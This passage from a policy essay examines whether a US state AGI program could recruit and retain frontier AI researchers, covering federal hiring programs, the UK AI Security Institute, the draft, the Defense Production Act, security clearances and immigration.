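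The first of two recruiting provisions in Section 5 of the memorandum directs agencies to use "special hiring and pay authorities" and the Office of Personnel Management's new talent programs to hire technical AI staff faster. These authorities are exceptions that Congress has already granted, such as the separate pay system for some of the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff. A president can tell agencies to use them more, which may help where managers have been reluctant to do so. He cannot create new authorities or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the memorandum includes both limits.

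The second provision, which is newer, gave OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, made up of AI experts outside government who would support federal work on national security "as needed". A reserve fits the job market better than permanent posts do, because experts could keep their careers and equity, as in Detachment 201. The government could also call on more of them during a crisis.

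But the provision is a single sentence, which names nine officials who are to take part in setting up the reserve. It does not specify the reserve's size, budget, pay or length of service. A researcher could not tell whether joining means answering an occasional phone call or leaving a lab for six months, whether the government would arrange a clearance in advance, or whether a member could decline when called up. The provision also does not mention conflicts of interest, although a reserve of outside AI experts would consist largely of people with a financial interest in AI.

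The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. OPM only had to initiate efforts by then, so it could have met the deadline without recruiting anyone. In early December, it was still unclear whether the reserve had any members. The Super Intelligence Force, which includes Kupor, may discuss the reserve in its February report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, objects in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that a reserve founded on a memorandum has no appropriation and might not survive a change of administration. The events of 2025 make this a serious worry. The group wants Congress to charter a reserve of experts who already hold clearances and could start at short notice. It also proposes a pay system for AI staff outside the normal federal caps, and scholarships that require students to work for the government after they graduate.

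The scholarships are the shrewdest of these proposals because the government would compete for people before the frontier labs do, when the difference in pay is smallest. But they would take years to produce any specialists, and Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves only a year or two. A chartered reserve would be quicker and would fix the financial and legal problems. It would not settle who gets a researcher when the government and a lab both need them, and in a race to AGI the government is most likely to call up researchers when the labs need them too.

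Congress was considering smaller steps in June 2026. House drafts of the annual defense bill included a pilot program to bring Tech Force recruits into the Pentagon and another to hire quickly in critical technologies. Other provisions would require officials who buy weapons and software to understand AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that these measures would make the government a better buyer of AI but do little to help it build AI itself.

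### The British institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June it made the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report that September that the responsible department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. By the end of October the taskforce reported that its researchers had 150 years of combined experience.

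In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

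Some of these people came from the frontier labs. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left to become the institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at DeepMind, joined as a research director. Some people also left, including David Krueger, an academic who helped lead the research at the start and later moved to a university post in Montreal. These few examples don't establish a turnover rate, so the institute's record is better evidence about recruiting than about retention.

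The institute's 2025 advertisements for researchers offered £65,000 to £145,000 a year, roughly $85,000 to $190,000. To reach the higher figure, it added a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary, and in the top grade the allowance made up more than half of the total. This let one small organization pay specialists more without changing the pay scale for everyone else. But they still earned only about as much as an early-career engineer at Tech Force, and far less than a senior researcher at DeepMind, a few miles away.

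The institute could offer unusual work. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models. The institute's researchers could therefore examine competing companies' systems before release, which an employee of any one company could not do. They also had government computing power and could publish much of what they learned. The institute released Inspect, the testing software it had built, for free. In its job advertisements, it promised researchers the freedom to pursue their ideas without pressure to ship a product.

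### What separated the two records

| Effort | Commitment | Pay | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring drive, 2023–24 | Full time, various terms | Federal scales | More than 200 by July 2024 |
| Detachment 201 | One weekend a month | Under $1,000 a weekend | 7 by June 2026 |
| US Tech Force | Full time, two years | About $130,000 to $200,000 | About 500 by November 2026, against a goal of 1,000 |
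| War Force | Full time, up to two years | From $125,776 | Unclear |
| NSPM-11 reserve | "As needed" | Not specified | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | Full time | About $85,000 to $190,000 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |

The United States hired more technical people than Britain, with Tech Force alone hiring several times as many as the British institute. But Britain persuaded a few well-known researchers to leave frontier labs for full-time government work, while the American executives served one weekend a month and the full-time American recruits were mostly junior. Pay cannot explain this difference, since British salaries were no higher.

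Nationality does not explain it either, because the United States attracted the same kind of person as Britain when it offered the same kind of job. It set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress had given the institute only about $10 million, but in April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped invent a standard method of training them from human feedback. Christiano was running a nonprofit research group by then, so he did not have to leave a frontier lab, but he could surely have worked at one.

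The American institute lost momentum. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and later joined Anthropic. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more favorable to industry. The British institute also went through a change of government and a new name, but kept growing. Researchers who take a pay cut for a mission have good reason to care whether it will continue after the minister who announced it leaves office.

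This hiring gives supporters of a state AGI program some reason for encouragement. It shows that some serious researchers will work for a civil service salary. A hundred technical staff is not far short of the few hundred Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the British hired most of theirs in about two years. Testing a frontier model properly also takes some of the skills needed to build one, because testers have to draw out the model's best performance and sometimes train it further.

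The best-known recruits, however, had worked on safety or governance. Independent testing was close to an ideal job for them, and some might refuse to help a government race to AGI. Unlike the institute, a government that wants to build AGI needs to recruit dozens of the engineers who run the largest training runs, which frontier labs pay most to protect. It could not count on a concern for safety to attract them.

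The institute also depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI could let British officials test a model because Britain was not going to sell a competing one, and a favorable result might help the company. If Britain had been building its own AGI, the labs would have had strong reasons to withhold their models and fight to keep their staff.

Much like Los Alamos in 1943, the institute had little direct competition for researchers who wanted to do its work, because almost no private employer can let them test unreleased models from several rival companies. Researchers who want to build frontier models can already do so at the labs, so a state AGI program would not have the institute's advantage unless the labs were no longer free to build those models independently.

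## What the draft and the Defense Production Act could compel

The federal hiring programs of the 2020s all relied on volunteers. If too few researchers volunteered for a state AGI program, the government might consider compelling others to join. American law gives the president considerable power to direct a company's work, but very little power to decide who works there.

### The draft in 2026

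The president cannot draft anyone without a new act of Congress. The Military Selective Service Act is still in force, but the authority to induct men under it lapsed on July 1, 1973. Nearly all male citizens and immigrants must still register at 18 with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, and it accepts registrations until they turn 26. Women do not register, and the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion in 1981.

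Draft registration is supposed to become automatic in December 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). In December 2025 Congress told Selective Service to find men under 26 in other government records and register them itself. The preparations do not look finished. *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (Hasbrouck, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew its proposed rules on July 23, after the White House had held them for almost four months. As of November 27 the agency had published no details of the program, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a campaign leaflet from COMD. Hasbrouck and COMD both oppose the draft, but the agency could easily contradict them if they were wrong.

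Automatic registration would give the government a more complete list, since COMD estimates millions of men have failed or refused to register. But it would do little for a state AGI program. The registry records names, addresses and dates of birth but not occupations, and a draft based on it would not reach anyone over 25. It could reach a young researcher like Matt Deitke, who was 24 when Meta hired him, but would miss most people who have led a large training run. Draftees would also serve only 24 months under existing law.

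The nearest model for a draft by skill is the Health Care Personnel Delivery System, a standby plan that Congress ordered in 1987. If Congress passed further legislation in a national emergency, the Selective Service System would register men and women aged 20 to 45 in more than 60 health care fields and draft a small share of them. An AI version with the same age range would cover most American frontier researchers. The government drafted doctors during the Korean and Vietnam wars, so a draft by skill has a precedent.

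Doctors are much easier to draft than AI researchers. The government can find doctors through their licenses, and one qualified surgeon can usually stand in for another. No license identifies the researcher who can rescue a failing training run. A draft that in practice picked a few hundred employees of three or four companies would also be hard to defend as fair. In 2016 Congress asked a commission to study drafting people with scientific and computing skills regardless of age or sex. The commission's 2020 report favored a reserve of volunteers.

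The armed forces can assign draftees to a laboratory, as the Army did in the 1940s. Forcing civilians to stay in civilian jobs would be harder, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude and the Supreme Court's exception is for military service. President Roosevelt asked Congress in January 1944, and again a year later, for a national service law covering civilian work. The House passed a limited version, but the Senate rejected the final bill in April 1945. If Congress would not pass such a law during a total war, a state AGI program can hardly count on one in peacetime.

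### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is a partial test of whether a smaller war would bring back conscription. The fighting depleted American munitions, including interceptor missiles, and in June Trump used the Defense Production Act to increase supplies, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The war does not seem to have revived any serious proposal to draft people. Congress had ordered automatic registration the year before the war. COMD's leaflet, dated November 30, mentions no bill to resume inductions, and the group would have had strong reason to publicize one.

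A limited war can also bring a draft. The United States drafted about 1.5 million men during the Korean War because it needed infantry. Against Iran, the pressing shortage was of missiles. A race to AGI would probably be more like the Iranian case, since the scarce resources would be chips, electricity and a few hundred experts. The armed forces would have little reason to call up young men in large numbers, and without a call-up, researchers would not need deferments.

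### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies in peacetime as well as in war, which makes it a more likely tool for a state AGI program. Its main compulsory power is in Title I. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for national defense ahead of all others. He can also require a company to accept such a contract if it is capable of the work.

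In practice, a federal agency puts a priority rating on an order. NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors, says the vast majority of Pentagon contracts have a DO rating, which moves them ahead of unrated work if the delivery date requires it. A DX rating, which the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI, takes priority over both DO-rated and unrated work, and the secretary of defense gives it to very few programs. A company that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers, so an order to a frontier lab could also give the lab priority for a cloud company's chips.

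Willfully disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, and a lab might argue that building a custom military model is such a service. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to AI development, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this a practical question.

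The president's power under the Defense Production Act covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". This exception, which the U.S. Congress included in the original 1950 text, is the most important limit for staffing. The government can order a lab to put the state's program first, and the lab can assign its employees to that program, but an employee who objects can resign.

The act once included more of the wartime controls. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, it let the president requisition property, set wage and price ceilings and settle labor disputes until Congress let those powers expire in 1953. The wage power would be the most useful today, since it could stop companies from outbidding the program. The act now bans wage controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. The section containing that ban is one of the few that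 never expire, according to the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Other parts of the act rely on incentives or volunteers. Title III lets the president offer companies loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Title VII allows for a pool of industry executives whom the government could call into service (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The pool is much like the AI reserve in NSPM-11, and both consist of volunteers.

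Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. It lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), was one line in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2. If the act lapses again, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably place new rated orders under certain existing ones.

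A long lapse seems unlikely. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule on how the department will place its own rated orders, was due for publication on December 4, a week before the deadline. House bill H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 2031. The committee responsible approved it 41 to 0 in April, although the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The bill would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but this would be only a modest obstacle to an AGI program, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

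The stopgap funding law is a bigger obstacle for now. Until December 11, it bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A new state AGI program would have to wait for a full-year budget or get an exception.

### If fifty researchers resigned

Suppose Congress renews the act, and the Pentagon places a DX-rated order with a frontier lab in California for a new model to be delivered within twelve months. The lab has to accept, but the next day fifty senior researchers who ran its largest training runs resign.

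The order still binds the company, which has to move other staff off commercial products and tell the Pentagon if it expects to be late. But the company commits no crime if it tries and fails with the people it has left. The act also protects it from damages if its commercial customers sue over delays caused by the rated order.

The fifty researchers have not broken the law either. Most American employees can quit at any time, and courts do not order people to perform contracts for personal service. Even if the researchers had signed a promise to stay for four years, breaking it would at most cost them money. The government might use the act's investigative powers to demand documents and sworn testimony from them about how past experiments worked, but it could not make anyone design new ones.

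Secrecy law would limit what the researchers could disclose, but it would not stop them from leaving. Those with security clearances would have signed lifelong nondisclosure agreements, and they could go to prison for revealing classified information. Most of what they knew would probably predate the order, and unless the government had classified it, only trade secret law would protect it. The federal trade secrets statute lets a company sue a former employee who takes its files. It does not let a court stop that person from taking another job, or set conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows.

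A non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a rival for some time after leaving, would be more restrictive. California, where most American frontier research happens, voids nearly all such agreements. Congress could override state law, but even an enforceable non-compete would only keep the fifty away from rival labs. They could still retire, teach or do nothing for a year instead of working on the Pentagon's model.

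Export controls can require a researcher to get a license before sharing controlled technology with a foreign company, or with a foreign national inside the United States. They generally do not cover published research, and they would not prevent a researcher from moving from one American lab to another.

The government might get closer to the wartime limits on changing jobs by asking the labs not to hire one another's staff. Such an agreement would normally violate antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act also allows voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that follow an approved one a defense against antitrust claims. It is doubtful whether that defense would cover a no-hire agreement, and startups could decline to sign.

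This leaves retention pay. If each of the fifty wanted $11 million a year, about the average Anthropic holding spread over four years, keeping them would cost $550 million a year, or $3.1 billion at Deitke's reported rate. A program on the Manhattan Project's scale could afford either. The law also caps how much of each employee's pay the government can cover when it reimburses a contractor's costs, but agencies can make exceptions for some scientists and engineers, and a fixed-price contract would largely avoid the problem.

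Retention pay works best on people who would otherwise leave for more money. If the fifty resigned because they thought the program was wrong, some of them would probably refuse any sum, as Lise Meitner would surely have done in 1943. Paying people who threaten to resign also gives their colleagues a reason to do the same. The lab would do better to offer the bonuses before the order arrived, though it would then be paying many people who never intended to leave.

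### Whether compelled researchers would do good work

Even if Congress gave the government power over individual researchers, the government might not get much useful research from them. An employer can check that people are at their desks, but most research ideas fail, so it is hard to tell an honest failure from a halfhearted attempt. Candor is even harder to enforce. A state AGI program would depend on its staff to report that a model was behaving dangerously or that the whole plan was mistaken, and people forced to work there would have less reason to speak up.

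Defenders of compulsion can reply that the wartime draft made laboratory work attractive because the likely alternative was the infantry, and that it seldom forced anyone to do physics. The Soviet Union went much further around the same time, forcing imprisoned engineers to design weapons in prison workshops, where the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team produced a successful bomber. Evidently people can do excellent technical work under compulsion if the alternative is bad enough.

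This reply is right about the 1940s, but it depends on how bad the alternatives to taking part were. A frontier researcher who turns down a state AGI program in 2026 can expect a very well-paid job or a comfortable retirement. If Congress restored the draft for men under 26, the labs would ask for deferments for their young researchers, as wartime employers did, and unless the government refused, a researcher could avoid the Army by staying at the lab. The Soviet bomber is also weak evidence about candor, because test flights would expose a bad aircraft, whereas a researcher who kept quiet about a flaw in a model might never be found out.

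The Defense Production Act could reproduce some of the draft's effect without affecting employment contracts. If the government placed rated orders with every frontier lab, large enough to take up most of their chips, a researcher who quit one lab to avoid the program would find the next lab working on it too. Physicists who changed employers in 1943 were in much the same position. But the orders would have to displace most of the labs' commercial work, and researchers could still stop working on frontier models.

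## Foreign-born researchers, security clearances and jobs abroad

Even if government orders took up every American lab, researchers could still move to labs abroad. Many frontier researchers in the United States are immigrants, who could leave more easily than most Americans. A state AGI program might also have to turn some of them away, because American rules reserve security clearances (permission to see classified information) for citizens. The Manhattan Project had much less trouble with both problems, because foreign-born physicists had few other places to go and officials could let them into the project when they needed them.

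### Refugees and the British at Los Alamos

Enrico Fermi left Italy in December 1938, after new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing him on secret work. When Italy and the United States went to war in December 1941, he became an enemy alien and needed official permission to travel from New York to Chicago, where he was to build the first reactor. The government stopped classifying Italians as enemy aliens in October 1942, less than two months before the reactor ran. Fermi did not become a citizen until July 1944.

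Hans Bethe lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family. He had been an American citizen for about two years when he took charge of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

From late 1943 Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, several of them refugees too. Britain made Otto Frisch, an Austrian, a citizen within days so he could go, while Joseph Rotblat got special permission to keep his Polish nationality. General Groves accepted the British government's word that it had vetted them all.

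These researchers feared a German bomb, and they had nowhere better to do this kind of physics. Germany and Italy had driven many of them out, and Germany occupied France. Britain had its own bomb project but could not afford to build the plants, so it sent many of its best scientists to America.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, came to the Manhattan Project with the British group. The British security service had an old report of his politics but discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazi authorities, and the British bomb project was short of theorists. Fuchs joined that project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet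 Union a year or two.

Fast vetting was only part of this failure. British officials had years to look at Fuchs again, but they needed him and had little wish to find a problem. A rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, the rest of the British group and Fermi. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, a young physicist, or David Greenglass, an Army machinist, both New Yorkers who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

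### Where AI researchers come from

No public count shows where everyone at the frontier labs was born. The best substitutes are studies of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These studies treat the country of a person's first degree as their origin. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, found that 47 percent of authors at the 2022 conference were of Chinese origin, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among authors working at American institutions, 75 percent were of American or Chinese origin. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the Chinese share as 38 percent, which leaves about 37 percent for the Americans.

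The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference. Among authors at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had earned their first degree in China and about as many in the United States, so nearly two-thirds had begun their studies abroad.

Conference authors may not resemble frontier lab staff, who publish less. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may well have been higher.

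The most reliable count for a named team comes from Meta. When Mark Zuckerberg announced his superintelligence lab in June 2025, he named 11 new researchers. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported that all 11 were immigrants and that seven came from China, according to a company memo. A longer list of 44 staff, supposedly supplied by an anonymous employee, leaked the following month. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* describes half of them as Chinese and three-quarters as first-generation immigrants. The leaked list deserves less trust because of its source, but immigrants are a majority on both lists.

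Most of the Chinese researchers who had settled in America by 2019 have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three worked elsewhere. The 87 stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

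The ten who went to China included some very capable people. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models.

Younger Chinese researchers are increasingly staying in China or returning there. The share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who had remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Among Chinese authors who went abroad for graduate school, the share who had returned rose from 12 to 28 percent over the same period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone.

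These figures are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's, because the 100 researchers they followed already had careers in America by 2019. If a state program started in 2027, most of that generation would probably still be in the country, with fewer young people arriving to join them.

### How a clearance works

A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a researcher's application for a clearance and show that the job requires access to classified information. The applicant then fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, debts, foreign travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Finally, an adjudicator decides whether the person is an acceptable risk.

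Close relatives abroad count against a clearance applicant if a foreign government could put pressure on them. Bethe's father lived in Frankfurt throughout the war, which would raise this concern today. So would a naturalized researcher's parents in Beijing, even though the researcher is fully eligible by law.

A contractor's employee seeking a first Top Secret clearance waits an average of 243 days, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. An eight-month wait would have taken up nearly a third of the time a physicist at Los Alamos had before the first bomb test.

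Older official figures are lower, partly because they covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that much of the data from 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. The backlog has also grown, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

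An AGI program would probably wait less than the average. The council estimates that about 80 percent of the people agencies vet can start work on a preliminary decision. That figure includes many people whose jobs involve no secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data. Someone who already has a clearance can transfer within the Pentagon in about two days. A president who cared about the program could also have its few hundred cases handled first.

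Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits eligibility for classified information to U.S. citizens. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, a noncitizen must have an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise to get one, and the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available.

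A leading AI researcher could plausibly meet that test, but the authorization would be of limited use. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one program or project and ends when that work does, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs most background investigations. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways also rules out interim access while the request is pending. If the government classified its best model as Top Secret, no noncitizen could work on it directly under these rules.

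The president could change the clearance rules by executive order, without Congress. Groves had similar discretion in 1943. His security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because of his communist friends and relatives, and that July Groves ordered them to clear him anyway because he was "absolutely essential to the project". A modern president could make the same judgment about a Chinese or French researcher, but would have to defend it if the researcher turned out to be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs did.

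### How many of 300 researchers would be eligible

Suppose a program wants 300 core researchers, about the size Leopold Aschenbrenner had in mind, and admits only citizens. The number eligible is then:

eligible researchers = 300 × share who are citizens

No lab publishes that share. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of the people earning AI-related doctorates in the United States were noncitizens. If the same were true of the 300, almost 150 of them could not apply.

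| Basis for the estimate | Share assumed eligible | Eligible out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens among new AI-related PhDs | just over 50% | just over 150 |
| American first degrees among US-based NeurIPS authors, 2025 | about 35% | about 105 |
| Staff on the leaked Meta list who were not first-generation immigrants | 25% | 75 |

The bottom two rows are too low if read as counts of citizens, because many immigrants have naturalized. The first row misses graduates who became citizens later. If a fifth of the 150 noncitizens had done so, the number eligible would rise to about 180. But frontier labs also hire people who trained entirely abroad, and Lawfare puts the noncitizen share of doctorates in AI-related fields above half. Both facts would lower the number. About 150 is a reasonable central guess, though the true figure could easily be 100 or 200.

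Most of those 150 probably have no clearance, so few could start at once. Some would fail the background check or decline it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* warns that it might be impossible to complete checks on a large fraction of the people such a project would want. Its evidence is the share of top researchers worldwide who come from China, which overstates the problem for an American program. But the Meta lists suggest that the worry is sound for the most sought-after people.

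The government could make some of the others citizens faster. An immigrant usually needs five years of permanent residence first, and getting permanent residence can take years, especially for people from China and India. The law allows quicker naturalization for extraordinary contributions to national security, but only for five people a year. Between 2009 and 2016 the armed forces recruited more than 10,000 noncitizens with medical or language skills and offered them a fast route to citizenship. The Pentagon stopped taking new recruits into the program because of security concerns, and it had trouble screening those it already had. Congress could create a similar route for AI researchers, but the new citizens would still have to pass the background check.

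Researchers from allied countries would be easier to admit. The United States has agreements with Britain and other allies under which each government vouches for its own cleared citizens, much as Britain did for its scientists in 1943. Under these agreements, a program could admit a British researcher whom the British government had vetted, if the US government agreed to share the secrets. The agreements would not help it admit researchers from China, the largest foreign group.

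### Labs abroad and the H-1B fee

A researcher who declined to join the program, or whom it turned down, would have more choices than Fermi had. Google DeepMind is based in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices. Paris has Mistral, which trains its own large models. Abu Dhabi has a university devoted to AI and a state-funded institute that built the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has a state-backed AI company, Humain. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing.

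That salary is far below Meta's, and few labs outside the United States can offer as much computing power as the American companies. The London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind belong to American firms, so a program that took control of the parent companies might also control the work done there. For the strongest researchers, moving abroad would therefore usually mean lower pay and less computing power. But they could still build large models, whereas a physicist who left the Manhattan Project for another country could not have continued working on the bomb.

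American immigration policy has made jobs abroad more attractive. On September 19, 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The government later explained the fee applied only to people outside the country, which exempted foreign students graduating from American universities.

More than a year of litigation over the fee followed, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) covers up to November 23, 2026 in its guide *Visa and immigration policy*. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but another in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. In July, an appeals court refused to put that ruling on hold (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump extended the fee for another year in September, but a third judge blocked it on September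 30, and the Department of Homeland Security has suspended it while the cases continue.

The department has meanwhile proposed a replacement fee of $103,265 on every petition that falls under the annual H-1B quota. Most companies are subject to the quota, even when they hire foreign graduates already in the country, so the new fee could apply to many people the first one did not cover. It will probably face lawsuits as well.

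A $100,000 fee would not stop Meta from hiring someone like Matt Deitke, because it is less than 0.2% of his reported yearly pay. It matters much more to a startup hiring its third engineer, or to a student in Beijing choosing where to do a doctorate. The fee would affect a state program slowly and indirectly, by reducing the number of foreign researchers who come to America and eventually become citizens.

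### China's limits on travel

China has restricted travel by its own AI researchers over the same period. In early 2025, GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reported that officials were advising leading researchers and executives to avoid the United States, though there was no formal ban. Controls on DeepSeek's staff followed. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that important AI staff at other private companies, including Alibaba, also needed approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. It is unclear exactly whom the restrictions cover.

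New rules in September gave the Chinese government formal legal power to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export laws in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two weeks later, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children now needed permission even for short trips. The report said the requirement was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

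These limits make it hard for an American program to recruit directly from China's labs, but they may also help it keep Chinese researchers who are already in the United States. A researcher who accepts a job at DeepSeek in 2027 may not be able to leave again, which would be a serious concern for anyone with a career and friends in California. The limits also give an American adjudicator more reason to worry about applicants whose families live in China, because Beijing has shown it is willing to restrict relatives.

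### Screening and the loss of talent

One reason for strict screening is that people do steal AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who had worked at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A state AGI program would be a far more valuable target. Fuchs's case suggests how much damage one trusted scientist can do. A stolen model would also be easier to use than a bomb design, because the thief could run it without first building a plutonium plant.

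But citizenship is a weak test of loyalty, since Hall and Greenglass would have passed it. No hiring rule would have prevented another breach that Metz and Tan mention, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The useful parts of vetting examine a person's debts, contacts, conduct and access to data, and the government can apply them to citizens and noncitizens alike. Someone who spent their first 25 years in China is harder to vet well, because American investigators cannot easily check records or interview neighbors there. This is the best argument for treating such applicants differently.

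Critics of restrictions argue that losing foreign talent is the greater danger. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the Carnegie study, thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Suspicion can also alienate researchers. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of Chinese university researchers in America said they felt racially profiled by the government. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat, and wrote that he did not see "a way for me to stay".

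The evidence that people would leave the country is weaker than the evidence that they would refuse the program. Yao moved to another American lab, and 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed in America through years of suspicion. But all of them could find unclassified work there. If the government absorbed the frontier labs into a citizens-only program, there would be less of that work, and the 87 percent figure would no longer be much of a guide to how many would stay.

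A program could reduce the loss by keeping only part of the work secret. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs does not require direct access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In his view, the strictest protections need to cover only small groups working on the frontier models. Noncitizens could then study training methods on smaller models, build evaluations or work on safety in an outer team.

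This would be the most practical arrangement, but it has a drawback that Los Alamos avoided by opening its weekly colloquium to all its scientists. Many of the program's best researchers would be on the outer team, where they could not see the results of the largest training runs or discuss them freely with colleagues inside. A lab in London or Paris might have fewer chips, but it could let them work on its best model.

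## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and disagreement over the enemy

A researcher who could get a clearance and live on the salary might still refuse to join a state AGI program because of what the government would do with AGI. In the 1940s, fear of a German bomb overcame that objection for most physicists, at least while the war lasted. No rival has had the same effect on AI researchers. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over two uses of AI led many of them to say publicly what they would not want their work used for.

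### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

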